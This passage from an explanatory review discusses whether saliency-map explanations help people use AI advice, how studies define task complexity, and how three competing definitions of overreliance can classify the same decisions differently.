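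Saliency maps sometimes improved performance, but in many experiments they made no difference or made it worse. They helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output, than when people had to judge the image. Haag excluded prediction tasks, so the pooled estimate is more relevant to people who use AI advice at work.

When people judged the image, heatmaps usually helped only if the AI was right. The maps may have reduced underreliance without changing overreliance, which would improve calibration. But the same pattern could appear if the maps made people more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, and the experiments included too few wrong recommendations to show the harm. The method used to compute the map made surprisingly little difference.

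### Easy and hard tasks averaged together

The strawberry study is the second of Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada's experiments on the amount of explanation. The best display differed between the simple and complex versions of its task. Haag averaged each group's accuracy across the two versions to get one score per display. If a heatmap helped on one version and hurt on the other, its average effect could be close to zero.

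Haag did not analyse difficulty as a factor. The review of saliency maps considered how complex the images were and how similar the categories looked, but found only limited evidence on such image features.

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, found the same neglect in research on AI advice generally. They surveyed 127 articles from 2019 to 2022 and named only three that took task complexity into account in their design. In one, people with AI help performed worse when there were more features to consider, and in another they struggled to detect the AI's errors. In the third, complexity made no difference, apparently because people improved with practice.

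Three researchers at Delft University of Technology suggest scoring every task on three dimensions that Robert Wood proposed in the 1980s. Component complexity is the number of separate pieces of information, coordinative complexity is the number of steps, and dynamic complexity is how much either of these changes during the task. Suppose someone uses seven facts and the AI's prediction to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The task scores 8 for component complexity because there are eight pieces of information. It scores 3 for coordinative complexity because the person makes a first decision, reads the AI's prediction and makes a final decision. It scores 0 for dynamic complexity because nothing changes during the task.

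Published versions of the reoffending prediction task vary widely. In the survey's examples, the number of steps ranges from 10 to 200, largely because each additional case counts as another step. Component complexity is between 8 and 11 in most of them but 132 in one, which combined the task with loan decisions and showed many plots. A result from one experiment may therefore not carry over even to another that nominally uses the same task.

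Scores of this kind would not settle whether heatmaps help more on hard tasks, because an explanation counts as information. Adding a heatmap raises a task's component complexity by one, so the version with a heatmap is by definition more complex than the version with bare advice. An interactive display that lets people change the values of $n$ features and watch the prediction respond adds

$$2^n-1-n$$

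to dynamic complexity. With seven features that is 120, on a scale where Salimzadeh and colleagues call anything from 4 upwards high.

The scores also don't reflect what makes an image hard to classify. Image classification tasks in the survey's examples have component scores of only 3 to 5. A clear photograph and one obscured by visual noise would presumably score the same, although people make many more errors on the noisy one.

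The experiments that vary difficulty define it differently. Vasconcelos used the size of a maze, Zhang used disagreement between people in one study and brain activity in another, Pharmer used how similar two manoeuvres were in safety, and Gardony used distance. Placing these on a common scale would require knowing how often people err on each item when working unaided. A pooled estimate for "hard tasks" would mix effort, ambiguity and poor visibility, which may well affect people's use of a heatmap differently.

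### Three meanings of overreliance

Results on reliance are hard to pool for a similar reason. Raees and Papangelis found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments use the traditional definition, which is based only on whether the final decision agrees with right or wrong advice. Ten others use the approach behind RAIR and RSR. Two use a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on people did good or harm. The table shows how each definition would classify the same events.

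| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | RAIR and RSR | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

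When a person corrects a mistake thanks to the AI, one definition counts this as appropriate reliance and another as beneficial overreliance. The choice of measure can also determine whether a heatmap looks successful. In the hundred cases, heatmap C raised accuracy and RAIR, but it lowered RSR and increased overreliance. Meta-analyses of these four measures could therefore produce opposite results from the same experiments.

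The last row of the table matters most for difficult tasks. Suppose people ignore the AI and answer yes-or-no questions by themselves, getting 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong, whether or not the AI is right. When the advice is wrong, their errors match it by coincidence, so the traditional measure puts their overreliance at 10% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, even though they never relied on the AI. Their RSR would be 100% at both levels, because they never abandon a right answer.

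Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty among the influences that make reliance less appropriate. An unknown share of any such effect may be errors that people would have made without AI. To distinguish these errors from inappropriate reliance, researchers need either each person's answer before they see the AI's advice or a group that works on the same cases without AI.
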